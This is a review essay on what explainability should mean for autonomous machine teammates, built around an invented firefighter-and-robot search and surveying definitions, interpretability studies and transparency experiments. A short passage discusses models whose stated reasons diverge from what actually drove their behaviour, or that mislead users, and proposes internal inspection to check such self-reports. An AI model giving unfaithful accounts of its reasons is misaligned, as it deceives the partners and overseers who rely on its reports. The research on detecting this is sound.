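# What explainability should mean for autonomous teammates in human-machine teams

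## Human-machine teams and what researchers ask of a machine teammate

A human-machine team consists of at least one person and one autonomous machine that pursue a shared goal through interdependent work. The machine, called the autonomous teammate, chooses some of its own actions and has a distinct role, such as scouting ahead of a patrol or watching a computer network for intruders. People who depend on its work need to understand, for example, what it is about to do or where it is likely to fail. Explainability, in the broad sense used here, is the machine's ability to give its partners the understanding that their joint work requires. Researchers disagree about what partners need to understand and how much, partly because they define explainability differently.

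### Tools and teammates

A pilot's life depends on the autopilot, but the pilot treats it as one of the aircraft's controls, entering a heading and an altitude. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) argue in *Human–Autonomy Teaming* that the same pilot would probably recoil if an autonomous drone replaced their human wingman on a dangerous mission. The autopilot does one rigid job that the pilot can easily check. With the drone, the pilot has to give up control and trust it to help when needed. Unlike with an autopilot, the pilot also has to wonder whether the drone's assessment of the threats matches their own, and whether the two can communicate enough to keep up with events.

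Lyons and colleagues distinguish automation from autonomy. Designers or operators decide in advance where and when automation acts. An autonomous machine has some authority to direct its own actions and can adapt to situations its designers did not foresee. Both kinds of machine run algorithms, and Lyons and colleagues concede that the difference depends partly on how the person working with the machine perceives it.

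*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues, 2025) defines teamwork as interaction in which the machine acts independently and takes initiative, and the activities and outcomes of people and machine depend on each other. A warehouse cart that plans its own routes and steers around staff is autonomous, but it is not a teammate if nobody works with it. Members of human-machine teams usually have explicit roles, such as supervisor, performer or supporter.

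Lyons and colleagues set a longer list of requirements: agency, communication, a machine whose intent its partner can understand, shared mental models and interdependence. Three of these five concern what the partners know about each other, so a machine that nobody understands is not a teammate under this definition. This makes explainability necessary by definition, but it doesn't establish whether teams with an opaque machine do worse.

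### A firefighter and a robot

We use one invented example throughout. A firefighter and a tracked ground robot enter a smoke-filled building to search for victims. The robot's thermal camera picks up body heat through smoke, and the robot can enter rooms too hot for a person. It chooses its own route and reports by radio. It cannot lift anyone or force a jammed door, so the firefighter does that. Halfway down a corridor, the robot stops at a doorway, turns around and moves on to the next room. The firefighter must decide at once whether to go in. The room may be empty or too hot for the robot, or the robot may have given another room higher priority.

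The example is close to existing research. Verhagen and colleagues mention firefighters who remotely control explore-and-extinguish robots. One of the open design problems they list for the field is deciding what such robots should explain, and when, to a firefighter supervising a semi-autonomous search.

How badly the firefighter needs an answer depends on how tightly the two jobs are tied together. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, borrow four grades of interdependence from the psychology of human teams:

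- *Pooled*: each member contributes without interacting with the others. The firefighter takes one floor and the robot takes the other.
- *Sequential*: one member must act before another can. The robot scans a room, and then the firefighter enters it.
- *Reciprocal*: two members go back and forth, each responding to what the other has just done.
- *Intensive*: all members work jointly as a unit, as several firefighters and robots might during a rescue.

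The search in the example is strongly reciprocal because neither partner can find and bring out a victim alone. Much of the experimental literature concerns looser teams. Hughes and Habli classified 53 papers on human-AI teams and found five main kinds of team. The largest group, 18 studies, paired a person with an "AI assistant" that recommended an answer, typically in tasks such as labelling images, and left the final decision to the person. In principle, either could have done the task alone. They found no pooled teams.

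Hughes and Habli doubt that findings carry over from one kind of team to another. The doubt is serious for explainability because someone weighing a recommendation at a desk can ignore it and do the work alone, but the firefighter cannot. The machines in these experiments are also often stand-ins. According to *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), earlier studies relied overwhelmingly on single-user chatbots, video game bots or a hidden person playing the AI.

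### The quarrel over the word "teammate"

Some researchers want to stop calling machines teammates. The best known is the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who prefers "supertools" and tele-operated devices. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces his side of the dispute to the 1960s, when Douglas Engelbart pictured the computer as a means of augmenting people and J. C. R. Licklider pictured it as a colleague. On this view, the teammate metaphor blurs who is responsible when something goes wrong and also misdirects design. In a passage quoted in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), Shneiderman wrote that the metaphor "seems to encourage designers to emulate human abilities", when computers have distinctive capabilities of their own. *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) records two further objections, that people may lose control of the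 machine and that current AI lacks the abilities of a real teammate.

Defenders of the word "teammate" reply that its critics confuse being a teammate to humans with being human. They argue that a machine can cooperate on an interdependent problem without resembling a person or performing perfectly. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* also reports the complaint that people who prefer to call machines tools base their argument on use cases much simpler than the complex, parallel work for which the teammate metaphor was coined. Users are divided too. In one study that Lyons and colleagues describe, about a third of workers who used technology they considered intelligent thought of it as a teammate.

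The need for explanation depends more on how much autonomy a robot has than on whether it is called a teammate or a supertool. If a supertool picks its own route, the firefighter still has to find out why it turned away from the door. A firefighter who steers the robot by remote control already knows where it is going and why, which removes much of the need for explanation, but someone then has to do the steering in the middle of a fire.

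### Situation awareness, mental models and calibrated trust

Three terms from research on how people work with machines recur in nearly every argument about what a partner should understand.

The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley distinguished three levels of *situation awareness*: perceiving what is going on, comprehending what it means and projecting what comes next. At level 1, the firefighter notices that the robot has stopped at a doorway. At level 2, the firefighter understands that the room is too hot for the robot. At level 3, the firefighter predicts that the robot will move on within seconds and leave the room unsearched. A firefighter who reaches only level 1 can see everything the robot does and still make the wrong decision.

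A *mental model* is a person's understanding of how the machine behaves, which the person uses to predict what it will do. Situation awareness concerns the present moment, whereas a mental model carries over from one fire to the next. If the firefighter believes that the robot skips rooms above a certain temperature, its turn at the doorway makes sense without an explanation. If the firefighter believes instead that the robot skips only empty rooms, they may assume nobody is inside and leave a victim to die. Team members can also share mental models, which, according to Lyons and colleagues, may cover the equipment, the task, the members' strengths and weaknesses, and the way the members interact. They point out that sharing everything would waste computation and bandwidth, so a machine partner has to select what is worth passing on and choose the right time for it.

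In the definition that Lyons and colleagues use, trust is a willingness to accept vulnerability because one expects a good outcome. *Calibrated trust* matches how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand. Thermal cameras, for example, work well in smoke but cannot see through ordinary window glass. A firefighter with calibrated trust accepts the machine's report that a smoky bedroom is empty but checks again behind a glass partition. A firefighter who trusts the machine too much leaves somebody behind the glass, while one who trusts it too little searches every room twice and runs short of air. The aim is therefore calibrated trust, although studies often measure trust as if more were simply better.

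### What researchers told Sonalysts

A small survey from 2023 suggests that researchers who study human-machine teams disagree on what an explainable teammate is. Sonalysts, an American company with a background in training and simulation, wanted to build a testbed, a simulated task in which researchers could study how to train human-AI teams. It invited 19 researchers from universities and government laboratories to comment on what features the testbed should have. McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023) report in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* that eleven answered parts of the survey and eight finished it. One open question asked whether autonomous teammates should be "explainable" and what the word meant to the respondent.

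Five respondents offered definitions, which McCarthy and colleagues sorted into four elements. The table shows these elements alongside the firefighter's problem. The counts add up to six because one definition covered two elements.

| What the human partner understands | Respondents | What the firefighter would know |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's decisions, intentions and actions | 2 | The robot has decided to skip this room and is heading for the next one |
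| How it did something, why, and how well | 1 | It skipped the room because of the heat, after scanning only the part near the door |
| What it can and cannot do | 2 | It cannot detect a person behind glass |
| Its purpose and role in the team | 1 | Its job is to find victims, and bringing them out is the firefighter's |

These are different kinds of knowledge, and a machine could supply one without the others. A briefing before the fire could cover the robot's role and most of its limits, but nobody can explain in advance why it will turn away from a particular door. One respondent defined explainability as people having an accurate or nearly accurate mental model of the teammate's capabilities and limitations, without specifying how they would get it. This definition covers much more than a machine stating its reasons.

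Respondents were just as divided on how important explainability is. Two called it critical. Two called it important, though one of them warned against missing the good in pursuit of the perfect. Two thought it desirable but not required, and two said the ability to adjust it might be a good feature. These groups overlap, since one respondent wrote both that teammates do not have to be explainable and that the option would be nice for researchers who want to manipulate explainability.

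The survey is too small to show how common any of these views is. Sonalysts chose the 19 people itself, and fewer than half of them finished. Each group had only two respondents, so one changed answer would have put one view in the lead. The setting also shaped the replies. An experimenter wants adjustable explainability to switch it on for some participants and off for others, which has no bearing on whether a firefighter needs it. One respondent, commenting on what Sonalysts should build, saw little place for most such abilities in the testbed and called trying to meet everyone's expectations of the AI "daunting and unattainable".

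The survey shows only that specialists in one small field meant different things by explainability when they answered the same question. That may account for part of their disagreement about its importance, since Sonalysts asked in a single question what it meant and whether it was necessary. The respondent who thought explainability unnecessary defined it as understanding why the machine made a decision, and noted that much current AI does not offer this. Another called it critical, but meant knowledge of the machine's role, which is possible even with the most opaque system. These two might not disagree at all. With one person on each side, this is only a suggestion, and the other respondent who called explainability critical was thinking of decisions and intentions.

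The respondents agreed more closely on the items they rated from 1 to 5, none of which mentioned explanations, though several described things an explainable teammate would do. The eight respondents gave an average of 4.5 to the requirement that autonomous teammates accurately monitor and report their status, and 4.25 to the requirement that they warn people about conditions in which the teammates are likely to fail. Reporting a status is more transparency than explanation, because it discloses a state without giving a reason for it.

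Sonalysts did not pursue explainability further. McCarthy and colleagues advised against an in-depth follow-up discussion of it because the immediate goal was a testbed, not agent development. Several respondents had recommended using an existing testbed, and the third report in the series (2023) reviews the candidates.

A companion survey went to people closer to the intended users. Sonalysts invited 13 of its own employees who had military backgrounds and command-and-control experience, and 12 completed it (McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues, 2023). Sonalysts asked them what would lead them to trust or distrust a machine teammate and which characteristics mattered for a testbed, but not, as in the other survey, whether a teammate should be explainable. Three said they would trust a machine whose decision logic they understood. Two wanted it to signal when a problem was "out of bounds", and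 two cited a history of good performance. Only one gave explanations as a reason for trust, though two listed them among the characteristics a testbed should include. One respondent would distrust a machine that recommended something the team had not considered, especially if it gave no justification.

These answers suggest that a reason matters most when people are surprised, but they are predictions from respondents who had little or no experience with autonomous agents. The respondents mostly knew recommender systems and safety features in cars. They were also describing what would make them trust a machine, and people can trust a machine more than they should.

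Neither survey settles what a human partner must understand about an autonomous teammate. It could be the teammate's intentions, reasons, role, limits, or some mixture that changes with the task. The surveys also leave open whether a team requires that understanding or only benefits from it.

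## How explaining oneself to a teammate differs from model interpretability

Like the Sonalysts respondents, researchers often mean different things by the same word. They have four words for how well people can make sense of a machine (transparency, interpretability, explainability and understandability), and they often use one where a colleague would use another. Verhagen (2026) collected published definitions in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* and found that researchers had defined each of the four, at least once, as how understandable the system is to people. Some definitions also conflict. For example, Rosenfeld and Richardson use "explainability" for a user's ability to understand an algorithm, while Verhagen would call that "understandability" and keep "explainability" for what the machine does to produce that understanding.

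*Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 30 surveys of explainable AI and found the same inconsistency. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) uses "transparency" as an umbrella term for interpretability, explainability and support for audits. A fire service that orders a "transparent" robot could therefore receive one that displays its status, one that gives reasons or one that keeps logs.

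### Two attempts at order

In 2021, Verhagen, Mark Neerincx and Myrthe Tielman published one attempt to clarify the terms, which Verhagen reprints in his dissertation. They distinguish what a machine does from what its user understands as a result.

*Transparency* means that a machine discloses facts about itself, such as a goal, a belief, a decision or the kind of user its designers had in mind. *Explainability* means that it also clarifies those facts by showing what caused them and how they relate to each other. For example, a rescue machine discloses a decision when it tells its partner that they should search the kitchen. If it adds that its sensors show two people trapped there, it has explained the decision.

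The other two terms describe the user. *Interpretability* is the extent to which users can draw their own conclusions from what a system discloses. Those conclusions may be wrong. If a machine discloses only that it will save all the children first, its partner might infer that the area holds many children and few adults, when the real reason is a norm that children are the most vulnerable. *Understandability* is the extent to which users know how the disclosed facts are connected, and it takes them less effort because the machine has supplied the connections.

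This gives three kinds of system. The robot in the corridor is incomprehensible if it turns away from the door in silence, interpretable if it reports that it will not search the room, and understandable if it also reports that the heat is the reason.

The framework leaves out people who wrongly believe they understand the machine, a gap its creators acknowledge. That false belief is the danger for a firefighter deciding whether to open a door. The framework also began as a set of claims to test. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman proposed pausing a simulated rescue at random moments and asking the human partner what the machine would do next and why.

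*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of the research by the US National Academies for military use, instead divides the subject, which it calls "transparency", by time. *Display transparency* gives the operator a real-time understanding of what the machine is doing, as part of situation awareness. *Explainability* gives backward-looking information about the logic or reasoning behind what the machine did or recommended. The report separates the two because, it argues, people under heavy workload cannot absorb long explanations. It expects them to decide from the display in fast operations, while explanations will mostly improve the mental model they bring to the next operation. A footnote allows an exception for explanations that anticipate a question, which may arrive with a decision or before it.

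The two schemes classify some ordinary messages differently. Suppose the robot's display reads "leaving, too hot" as the robot turns. Under Verhagen's scheme, this is an explanation because it gives a cause. By the National Academies committee's standard, it is display transparency. The committee counts reasons among the things that a transparent system makes available, and its evidence for display transparency includes an experiment in which the display showed the machine's reasoning. A log produced after the fire that lists the rooms the robot entered, without reasons, is disclosure under Verhagen's scheme. It fits neither of the committee's categories because it is not real-time and contains no rationale.

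This report follows Verhagen in distinguishing transparency from explanation by content. Transparency means disclosing information, an explanation clarifies why or how, and timing is a separate question. The firefighter needs a reason while still in the corridor, and that need is harder to state if explanations are defined as coming after the fact. The report departs from Verhagen in two ways. It keeps the broad sense of explainability given earlier, because some of the understanding that partners need comes from plain disclosure. It also limits interpretability, which in his framework applies to any user, to *model interpretability*, meaning how far a specialist can follow the way a model turns inputs into outputs. Understandability still refers to what the partner has actually grasped.

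### Data-driven and goal-driven explanation

Research on explainable AI is divided in a similar way. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes data-driven work as explaining a "black-box" machine-learning system's decision, given its input data. Goal-driven work aims to build robots and software agents that can justify their behaviour to a lay user.

Data-driven and goal-driven explanations could both concern the same robot at the same door. A data-driven explanation might mark the parts of the thermal image that led a classifier to output "no person". A goal-driven explanation would be that the robot is looking for victims and believes the room is too hot for it, so it has moved on. Verhagen places his own framework in the goal-driven branch and notes that people supply such explanations themselves when a machine doesn't. For example, someone who sees a robot enter a burning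 house assumes that its goal is to save a victim, whether or not that is true.

Model interpretability belongs mostly to the data-driven branch, and a recent example shows how far it is from a report over the radio.

### Looking inside a robot's controller

A growing number of robots run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Each layer of the network produces long lists of numbers, which specialists can print but cannot directly interpret. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that the network represents far more quantities than each list has numbers, so each number mixes parts of many quantities, and a single quantity, such as the gripper's action, is spread over several numbers.

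In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate these mixtures. It converts each list *h* into a new, usually longer list *z* in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds *h* from *z*. Training reduces the squared difference between the original and rebuilt lists. Researchers call each entry of *z* a feature and hope that it tracks one quantity. For OpenVLA, one of the study's two robot models, the autoencoder turned 4,096 numbers into 32,768 features, of which about 64 were active at a time.

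Researchers can often name a feature in a language model from the text that activates it. A robot's output is movement, so Jin and colleagues tied features to events in the robot's behaviour. They recorded 50 attempts at each simulated task and reduced the path of the robot's hand to the few points needed to redraw it in straight lines. They grouped these points into recurring events, such as grasping or releasing an object, and ranked the features by how closely changes in their activity coincided with an event.

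Then they intervened. They multiplied one feature by a factor α, which gave an edited list *z′*, and added only the resulting change to the network's own numbers:

*h′* = *h* + Dec(*z′*) − Dec(*z*)

Here Dec is the step that turns features back into an ordinary list. Setting α to 0 switches the feature off, and setting α above 1 amplifies it.

OpenVLA normally succeeded in 68.0% of attempts. When Jin and colleagues switched off its top-ranked features one at a time, success fell to 48.8% on average. Switching off randomly chosen features made no real difference (68.7%). In the other model, π0.5, switching off single features in the part that processes images and language had little effect, but switching off one highly ranked feature in the part that produces movement usually cut success from 96.4% to almost zero. Amplifying one feature in that part made the simulated arm lift a bowl about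 7 cm higher, and the arm still completed the task in all 20 trials.

These findings about a robot's controller are causal, but they fall short of an explanation in words. Jin and colleagues report that the meaning of individual features remains unclear. A close reconstruction also does not guarantee that the autoencoder has captured what matters. In the OpenVLA layer they used, the rebuilt lists preserved 99.5% of the variation in the originals, but running the robot on the rebuilt lists alone halved its success rate, to 34.8%.

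### Where the two part ways

Jin and colleagues explain a computation by identifying which internal quantities drive the arm. The firefighter is asking about conduct in a shared task, specifically what the robot's turn at the door means for the search. Even a full account of the network's features at that moment would leave out the firefighter's part in the search, which is what makes the question urgent.

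The audiences also differ. Raza and colleagues describe interpretability as mainly for developers, researchers and auditors, and explainability as mainly for the people who rely on the system. Kong and colleagues assign the work to different professions, with algorithm researchers making models explainable while designers, developers and cognitive scientists build the interface that presents the explanation to an operator. Reading a chart of feature activity requires knowing how the network is built, so a firefighter needs an explanation in familiar terms, such as doors, heat and air supply.

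The interpretability study required recorded attempts, a trained autoencoder and many repeated trials, and no one needed the result immediately. A teammate's explanation has to fit the pace of the work, though researchers disagree about what that implies. According to the National Academies committee, some expect machines that keep learning to change faster than people can update their mental models of them, which would make live displays more important. Others expect operators in demanding military settings to be too overloaded to study a display, and would build understanding through training and briefings beforehand or debriefings afterwards. In the corridor, a debriefing comes too late for whoever is behind the door, but it could help the firefighter read the robot correctly at the next fire.

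Success is also measured differently. Kong and colleagues list measures for model explainability such as the accuracy, completeness and robustness of explanations. Jin and colleagues switched features off and counted successful attempts. An explanation to a teammate succeeds if the partner then predicts the machine better or makes a better decision, which has to be tested with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability and found that 128, or 0.7%, included some form of human study. This figure slightly overstates the problem, since some of the papers were never meant to help lay users, but most of this literature still has no evidence on whether its explanations would help a partner.

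This last difference comes partly from habit in interpretability research. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should judge interpretability by whether it helps people predict, prevent and diagnose failures, rather than by how accurately it represents a model's internals. If they did, engineers and firefighters would apply much the same test, although they would still need different information at different times.

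### A readable robot and an opaque one

If the robot ran on several hundred if-then rules, all shown on a screen strapped to the firefighter's forearm, its model would be as interpretable as a model can be. Anyone with an hour to spare could trace why the robot turned away from the door. But the firefighter has only a few seconds to decide, so the screen would be useless in that moment, even though the answer is on it. Experimenters have built milder versions of this set-up by showing people a machine partner's decision tree as they work together.

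MYCIN, an early medical expert system, explained its advice by printing the chain of rules it had followed. The National Academies committee credits such traces with improving trust and insight, but considers them poor explanations by human standards. It borrows the word "soliloquies" for explanations that recite a machine's entire reasoning to a listener who needed only one piece of it.

Making the model readable is only part of explaining it to the firefighter. The firefighter could build an accurate mental model by taking the time to study the rules in training. Otherwise, someone has to pick out the one rule that matters and put it into a few words.

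Suppose nobody can interpret a robot's neural network, but the robot announces every move before making it and always does what it announced. When it says "Leaving this room. Next door on the left," the firefighter can get out of its way, follow it or order it back. In Verhagen's terms, this robot discloses without clarifying, and he sensibly treats such a machine as one that people can already control and direct. But a reliable announcement is also enough to predict the robot's next move, so he goes too far in holding that people can predict a machine only once it has explained itself.

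The opaque robot has told the firefighter what it intends to do but not why, so they cannot tell whether it will skip the next hot room too, or whether someone might be lying in this one. The robot's message gives them much more than the forearm screen did in the same few seconds, but not enough to decide about the door.

A fully interpretable model does not guarantee that a partner will understand the machine in time to act, and the partner can know what the machine will do next without any access to its model.

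### Using interpretability to check what the machine reports

Defenders of interpretability can reasonably reply that the opaque robot's stated reasons may not be what drove its behaviour. If the robot adds "too hot" to its announcement, the firefighter has a reason, but only the robot's statement as evidence for it. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI agent's written reasoning is a self-report, which can diverge from what actually drove its behaviour.

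In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways of understanding language models. "Inspective" interpretability examines the model's internals, while in "agentic" interpretability the model explains itself in conversation and adapts to what the user seems to know. Despite its name, agentic interpretability is much closer to explaining oneself than to model interpretability as defined above. Kim and colleagues favour it for many purposes, but they concede that it may miss important behaviour in a model that misleads its users. They think inspection may suit high-stakes, safety-critical uses better.

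They also propose combining the two. Researchers would question a model while altering its internals, and its explanations would have to stay consistent with what the alterations revealed. With the robot, an engineer would look for a feature that tracks heat, suppress it and send the robot to a hot doorway. If the robot still turned away and still reported "too hot", heat could hardly be the whole reason. Jin and colleagues have shown that engineers can suppress a feature and observe the effect, but engineers still lack a reliable way to identify which feature represents heat.

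Inspection can also show engineers where to look for a fault. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), probes of a robot model's internal numbers could still recover the link between instruction and scene more than 99% of the time, which placed the fault later, in the part of the network that produces actions. A firefighter working with the robot would not need this information, but an engineer can use it to repair the robot.

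An engineer could check simple claims more easily without inspecting the network, for example by comparing the robot's reports of heat with a thermometer log from a hundred training fires. But the comparison only covers conditions like those in the training fires, and inspection might reveal a fault that only an unusual fire would trigger. The people who build and approve the robot therefore have a strong case for interpretability, but the firefighter doesn't necessarily need an interpretable model, because others can do the checking before the robot reaches a fire. People also dispute how closely a stated reason must match the machine's real one, which is the question of faithfulness.

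### Why tools for single predictions struggle with long tasks

Some recent work argues that many interpretability tools fit autonomous machines poorly, even when specialists use them. Researchers designed the best-known tools for models that take one input and give one output, but an agent acts over many steps, and its mistakes can build up.

Zhu and colleagues make the argument with SHAP, a popular method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. SHAP measures how the result changes with and without each input, across all 2ⁿ combinations of *n* inputs. This makes sense for the words in a job advertisement, but little sense for the components of an agent. Without perception there is nothing to plan from, so most combinations are either undefined or bound to fail, and no component has a separate share of the credit. Timing is also a problem, because an explanation of the step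 where a failure appears will miss a cause that lies several steps earlier. For example, a perception error at one step may narrow the agent's reasoning two steps later, distort its choice of tool two steps after that and cause a visible failure only at the seventh step.

Chaduvula and colleagues first tested explanations of a simple classifier that sorted job advertisements into IT and non-IT. The explanations were fairly stable when they perturbed the input (a rank correlation of 0.86). They then turned to software agents, including one that handled airline customer service. A separate language model read the log of each run, without being told the outcome, and flagged six kinds of fault. One of these, losing track of the state of the task (for example, by relying on outdated information), appeared in 53% of the failed airline runs and 19% of the successful ones. SHAP, applied to the same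 flags, ranked which faults mattered most across all runs but could not show where a particular run had gone wrong.

The comparison put SHAP at a disadvantage. It received only six yes-or-no flags for each run, with nothing about their order, so it could not have found the faulty step. The numbers are also small. The percentages work out to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper elsewhere counts 22 failures and 28 successes. The agreement among recent authors is weaker evidence than it would be from independent groups, because Zhu and colleagues, Chaduvula and colleagues, and Raza and colleagues, whose survey reaches a similar conclusion, come largely from one Toronto institute and share some members. The argument about SHAP's assumptions does not depend on the experiment, however, and it applies to a robot as much as to a booking agent.

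Suppose that ten minutes before reaching the door, the robot misjudged its position and marked the wrong room on its map as searched. It now turns away because its map shows nothing left to do there. A heat map of the camera image at the doorway would look normal. An engineer could find the error afterwards from a log that links the turn to the false entry, and the entry to the moment the robot made it. The firefighter needs only a report that the robot is skipping the room because its map shows the room as searched. Anyone who has just walked down that corridor can then correct the robot.

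## Understanding what the machine is doing and will do next

Two of the five researchers who defined explainability for Sonalysts mentioned the machine's decisions, intentions and actions. The firefighter can see some of the robot's actions, such as its turn at the doorway, but has to work out its intentions from what it reports or how it moves.

### Intentions and predictions

An intention is a goal plus some commitment to a plan for reaching it. The idea owes much to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in the 1980s that intending something is more than wanting it. People who intend to do something treat the matter as settled unless something important changes, and they start working out how to do it. Computer scientists built a similar idea into the belief-desire-intention framework for software agents. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara,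 2017) describes beliefs in this framework as the agent's information about the world, desires as the goals that motivate it, and intentions as the desires it has committed to achieving. The robot may have the goals of searching every room and saving its battery, but it intends to search the next room only once it has committed to doing so.

A person can predict the robot's next action even if the robot hasn't committed to it. For example, the firefighter can predict that the robot will turn left because the corridor turns left. The robot can also predict that its battery will run out in ten minutes, although it doesn't intend this to happen.

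The difference between predicting a robot's next action and knowing its goal matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose the robot is heading for a staircase and debris falls across it. A firefighter who knows that the robot intends to search the upper floor can expect it to look for another way up, while one who had only predicted that it would climb those stairs no longer knows what to expect.

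Engineers can forecast a machine's actions without knowing its intentions. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) describes a system by Wang and colleagues, who trained a separate model on records of an opaque game-playing agent. The model predicted the agent's next few moves and displayed them to the agent's human partner, which improved coordination. A display like this could keep the firefighter out of the robot's way for the next few metres, but it would not show which floor the robot was trying to reach.

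### Three levels of transparency

The most common scheme for deciding what a machine should display is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. Chen, Procci and colleagues developed it at the US Army Research Laboratory from Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, as described in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). The table applies the model to the robot as it turns away from the door, here the door to room 4.

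| Level | What the display shows | What the search robot would display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | "Searching ground floor for victims. Leaving room 4 for room 5." |
| 2 | Reasoning, and the constraints behind it | "Room 4 is above my heat limit. Room 5 is the nearest unsearched room." |
| 3 | Projected outcomes, chances of success and uncertainty | "Room 5 done in about two minutes. Room 4 stays unsearched. Heat may block the way back." |

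At level 1, the display shows what the machine is doing and what it plans to do. Chen and colleagues give the example of a control screen that draws a vehicle's possible route as a dashed line on a map and makes the line solid once the operator confirms the plan. The operator can therefore see whether a route is still under consideration or is one the vehicle will follow, which would be unclear from the text "route: corridor B" alone.

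Level 2 adds the reasons. One suggested display for a fleet of vehicles uses larger icons for vehicles that can arrive sooner and opacity to show how well each is equipped for the job. An operator can then quickly see why the software passed over the closest vehicle. Chen and colleagues call this transparency too, although it is explanation in the sense defined earlier.

Level 3 covers the machine's predictions, which may differ from its plans. The robot can plan to search room 5 and still estimate that it will probably have to turn back. Such estimates are hard to express because people misread probabilities, especially extreme ones. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small but raises the odds from 19:1 to 99:1. They recommend ranges or graphics over bare numbers.

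In Endsley's theory, each level of awareness builds on the one below. Chen and colleagues instead treat their levels as separate kinds of information, and suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested this. In the corridor, a display limited to those two items would give the firefighter the most urgent fact, that room 4 will stay unsearched, but would omit the heat, which could injure a firefighter who goes in.

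*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) extends the model to two-way communication, in which the person also informs the machine, and adds information about how the team divides its work. It keeps the three levels, but they now affect each other as the situation changes. If the robot finds the door to room 5 jammed, its projected outcome changes, which may change its plan and then the reasons it should display.

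Because the aim is calibrated trust, Chen and colleagues do not expect more transparency to always increase trust. Higher trust in an experiment therefore shows that the display worked only if people also became better at telling good advice from bad.

### An experiment with unmanned vehicles

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) measured this directly. College students acted as operators of a mixed group of unmanned vehicles defending a military base. For each mission, a software agent recommended Plan A, with Plan B as its second choice, and the student picked one. Plan A was wrong in three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent.

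Every student completed eight missions with each of three versions of the display. The simplest version showed only the plans. Another added the agent's reasoning, including the speed and capabilities of the vehicles. The fullest also showed projections and uncertainty, for example that the agent did not know how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

| Display | Students accepted a correct Plan A | Students rejected a wrong Plan A |
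|---|---|---|
| Plans only | about 76% | about 55% |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasoning, projection and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

According to Bhaskara's review, adding reasoning raised correct use of the agent's advice by 11 percentage points and correct rejection by 12. Adding projection and uncertainty raised correct use by another 2 points, which was not statistically significant, and correct rejection by another 14. Workload and response time did not rise with the amount of information. The top row of the table is derived from these gains by subtraction.

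The 14-point gain suggests that people question a machine more readily when it displays its uncertainty, and Bhaskara interprets it that way. But the fullest display added projection and uncertainty together, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped. The gains are also smaller than the percentages suggest. Each student saw only three wrong plans per display, so 14 points amounts to less than half a plan per student. Even with the fullest display, students accepted about one wrong plan in five.

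The information behind the agent's reasoning was always accurate, even when its recommendation was wrong. A robot in a burning building might not have accurate information, and a faulty sensor could corrupt both its decision and the reasons it displays.

### Where later results diverge

Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with projection and uncertainty on separate displays. Students again performed best with everything on the screen, but this time they took longer to decide. An early report of the study did not say whether the differences in performance were significant.

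A larger experiment contradicts Mercado and colleagues on whether transparency helps people reject bad advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each completed 200 vehicle missions with software that recommended the right vehicle 75% of the time. When the display included the software's calculations and projected outcomes, students accepted more correct advice, decided faster and reported a lower workload. But they did not reject wrong advice more often, and they became more inclined to agree with the software in general.

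The difference may come from how often the machines failed. The agent in the earlier experiment was wrong in 37.5% of missions, so students had good reason to check it. A study by Gegoff and colleagues, which the 2024 paper discusses, found that greater transparency helped people catch errors when they knew the machine was less reliable, but not when they knew it was highly reliable. People who knew it was highly reliable may have stopped examining the display.

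The 2024 experiment also tested a simple statement of uncertainty by showing about half of the students whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. When the software was only somewhat confident, these students rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its correct advice, so overall they did no better than students who never saw its confidence.

More information can also do harm. In one experiment with RoboLeader, software that recommends route changes for a convoy, some participants saw only the recommendation, some also saw a reason such as dense fog ahead, and others saw both the reason and the age of the report behind it. The reason alone made people less complacent and improved their choice of route. Adding that the report was an hour old eliminated these benefits, perhaps because participants did not know how to interpret it. The groups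 that performed worse also reported more trust in RoboLeader, which is the opposite of calibrated trust. In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the reasons mostly hurt those prone to complacency.

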